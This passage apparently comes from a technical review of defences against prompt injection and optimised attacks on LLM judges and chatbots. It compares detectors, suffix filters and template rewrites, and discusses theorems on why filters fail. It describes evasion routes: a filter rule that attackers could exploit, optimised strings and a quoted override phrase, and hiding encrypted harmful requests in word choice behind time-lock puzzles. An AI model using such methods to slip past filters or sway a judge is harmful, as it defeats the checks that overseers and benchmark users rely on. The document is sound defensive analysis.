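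Li and colleagues rank eight defences by the average of two losses: the share of attacks that still succeed and the share of ordinary behaviour lost. The LLM-based detector had the lowest, and therefore best, score at 30.3%. Using no defence would score 29.9%, because it would lose no ordinary behaviour, so none of the eight was worth using on this measure. A benchmark designed for settings with many attacks might weigh the two losses differently.

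The detectors' acceptance rates are probably imprecise. Their published averages and standard deviations are exactly what five or ten ordinary inputs per translation direction would produce, so each rate may be based on only 30 to 60 texts. The LLM-based detector's acceptance rate also varied between directions, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better on the emails in Shi and colleagues' study, with 2% false positives. But an email that asks for someone's passport number is easier to recognise than a translation with a few words aimed at a judge. The detector is also a language model, so an attacker can address commands to it, and using it adds a model call for every response.

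Rewriting the judge's prompt template took fewer resources. Li and colleagues replaced parts of Arena-Hard's template one at a time, keeping the changes that reduced the success rate of an attack that makes the judge's task look already completed. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the success rate fell from 96.3% to 14.2%. But with OpenChat-3.5, the judge they had used to choose the changes, it rose from 3.3% to 14.2%. A benchmark would therefore need to test a new template on its own judge.

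### Removing optimised strings

Some defences delete the suspicious part of a text and keep the rest. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) describes a method for removing optimised strings from the end of a prompt. One small model divides the prompt into roughly sentence-length segments, and a second classifies each segment as ordinary or adversarial. The filter deletes the adversarial segments and passes the remaining text to the chatbot.

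The classifier was trained on roughly 70% of a collection of about 419,000 optimised strings, combined with ordinary instructions. It learns directly what such strings look like, without using perplexity. In the evaluation, 20 strings were tried for each harmful request, and the attack counted as successful if any of them worked.

| Chatbot | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
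|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, improved attack | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, improved attack | 18.4% | 3.9% |

Khachaturov and Mullins summarise the remaining success rate as below 4%, but this does not hold for GPT-3.5. In one failure, the filter removed most of a string but left the words "involves grammar", which were enough to make GPT-3.5 answer.

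The filter also worked against two attacks that lower a prompt's perplexity by repeating parts of it. In a sample of 50 requests, it reduced the attacks' success rates on GPT-3.5 from 80% to 18% and from 78% to 16%.

A version of the classifier trained on benchmark responses could probably remove the optimised prefix from Zheng and colleagues' structured response. This would prevent nearly all the attack's wins when Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the judge. But with GPT-4 as the judge, it would only leave the structured response, which wins most comparisons without the prefix. The classifier has not learned to recognise readable imitations, and Khachaturov and Mullins warn that it might miss hand-crafted attacks.

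One of its rules for reducing false positives could also help an attacker. If the classifier flags a single segment with ordinary segments on both sides, the filter treats the flag as an error and leaves the segment in. The reasoning is that optimised strings rarely work in the middle of a prompt, but nobody has shown that this is true of attacks on judges.

### Code, tables and honest scores

Defences that edit text can damage honest responses without rejecting them. StruQ deletes every "##" from the data because Chen and colleagues found that attackers could use it as a substitute separator. But many chatbots use "##" for headings, and the C programming language uses it to join two parts of a name. The defence could therefore break a correct program before the judge receives it.

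The published tests provide little evidence about such damage. Khachaturov and Mullins measured how their filter affected answers to questions about facts, arithmetic and common sense, but not programming. Most scores changed by about one percent or less, but scores on WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, fell by 3.9% with one model and 5.1% with another. Li and colleagues included code in their tests of attacks but compared the defences only on translation.

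A detector of imitation forms could avoid many errors by looking for the wording of the judge's form instead of its layout. Honest answers to requests for structured data contain brackets, quotation marks and field names, but almost never whole sentences from the form. A rule against commands is harder to write because an honest explanation of prompt injection may quote "ignore the above", and only the context shows that the phrase is an example.

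Even a small error rate affects the ranking if the benchmark counts flagged responses as losses. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of responses, regardless of quality, lowers an honest model's win rate from 50% to 47.5%. If two models are equally good but one writes a lot of code, and the detector flags 10% of that model's responses and 1% of the other's, their win rates fall to 45% and 49.5%. Leaving flagged comparisons out of the average would avoid the automatic losses, but it could still distort the ranking if the detector flagged mostly a model's strongest or weakest answers. It would also let attackers hide their worst answers by getting them flagged.

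### When manipulation is rare

If 10 texts in 10,000 are manipulated and a detector catches nine of them, the share of its alarms that are correct depends almost entirely on its false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500 | 9 | 2% |
| 1% | about 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 9 | 90% |

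In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and p the share of texts that are manipulated, then

share of correct alarms = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Catching more attacks does little to raise the share of alarms that are correct. If a detector with a 5% false-positive rate caught all ten manipulated texts, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. At the rates Shi and colleagues reported for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share would be about 5%.

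Passing flagged texts to a second detector works better. If it also catches 90% of manipulated texts and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about eight manipulated texts and 25 ordinary ones remain flagged, so about a quarter of the flags are correct. In practice the errors would overlap, since both detectors are likely to flag an unusual but legitimate text.

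Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. A detector that flagged none of 3,000 ordinary texts could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. A test on 60 texts is too small to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 1%, even though nearly half of the alarms would be correct at 0.1% and only one in twelve at 1%.

### Limits against an informed adversary

An attacker who knows the detector can keep changing a text until it passes. Li and colleagues did not test against such attackers, and other research suggests the results would be worse. Tramèr (2021) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that most of the 14 image detectors he examined had been tested only against fixed attacks, and that attacks designed for a particular detector had since broken many such defences.

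Tramèr also proved a general limit. He considers a classifier that can either label an image or reject it as manipulated. It is robust up to a distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. From such a detector, one can build a classifier that never needs to reject an image and is just as robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use it.
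2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance every label the detector gives is correct.

The search would normally take far too long, so the proof does not provide a practical classifier. The reverse construction also works but is just as slow. Robust detection is therefore as hard as robust classification, to within a factor of two in distance and if computing time is unlimited. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% at a given distance, while the best known classifier reached 30% at half that distance.

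The only property of distance the proof uses is the triangle inequality, so it could be applied to texts by counting edits. It also assumes that the correct label stays the same within the distance considered. That is reasonable for faint noise in an image, but editing fifty words can turn a bad answer into a good one. The theorem is most relevant to short added phrases, such as those of Raina and colleagues. It doesn't show that the structured response is hard to detect, because that text is many edits away from an honest answer.

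*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some language models, no fast filter can recognise harmful prompts. The proof hides a harmful request in the prompt's choice of words. When a program writes text by sampling from a language model, a choice between two equally likely words uses one random bit. An attacker can replace the random bits with an encrypted request, which also looks random, so the resulting prompt resembles any other. A model built for the purpose can recover the bits from the words and decrypt the request.

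The attack gets past the filter with a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a fixed minimum time even with many computers. The attacker creates the puzzle and knows a shortcut. The model has enough time to solve it, but a filter that runs for much less time does not. A fast perplexity filter would flag these prompts at practically the same rate as innocent ones, whatever its threshold.

Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters that examine a model's outputs, even filters that run longer than the model. Here they assume that neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard that determines which outputs are harmful. Another theorem covers filters that edit prompts, as SmoothLLM does, if some hidden watermark survives the same edits.

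All these results depend on unproven but widely used assumptions in cryptography, including that time-lock puzzles exist. The results show that no filter can protect every possible model, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. GPT-4 was not built to decode messages hidden in word choices, and the structured response contains none. The maintainers of a benchmark can also ask people to review suspicious wins, which gives them access to the standard that the output theorem makes inaccessible. With only 805 responses to check, they could even use a filter slower than the judge, and the theorem about prompts does not cover such a filter.
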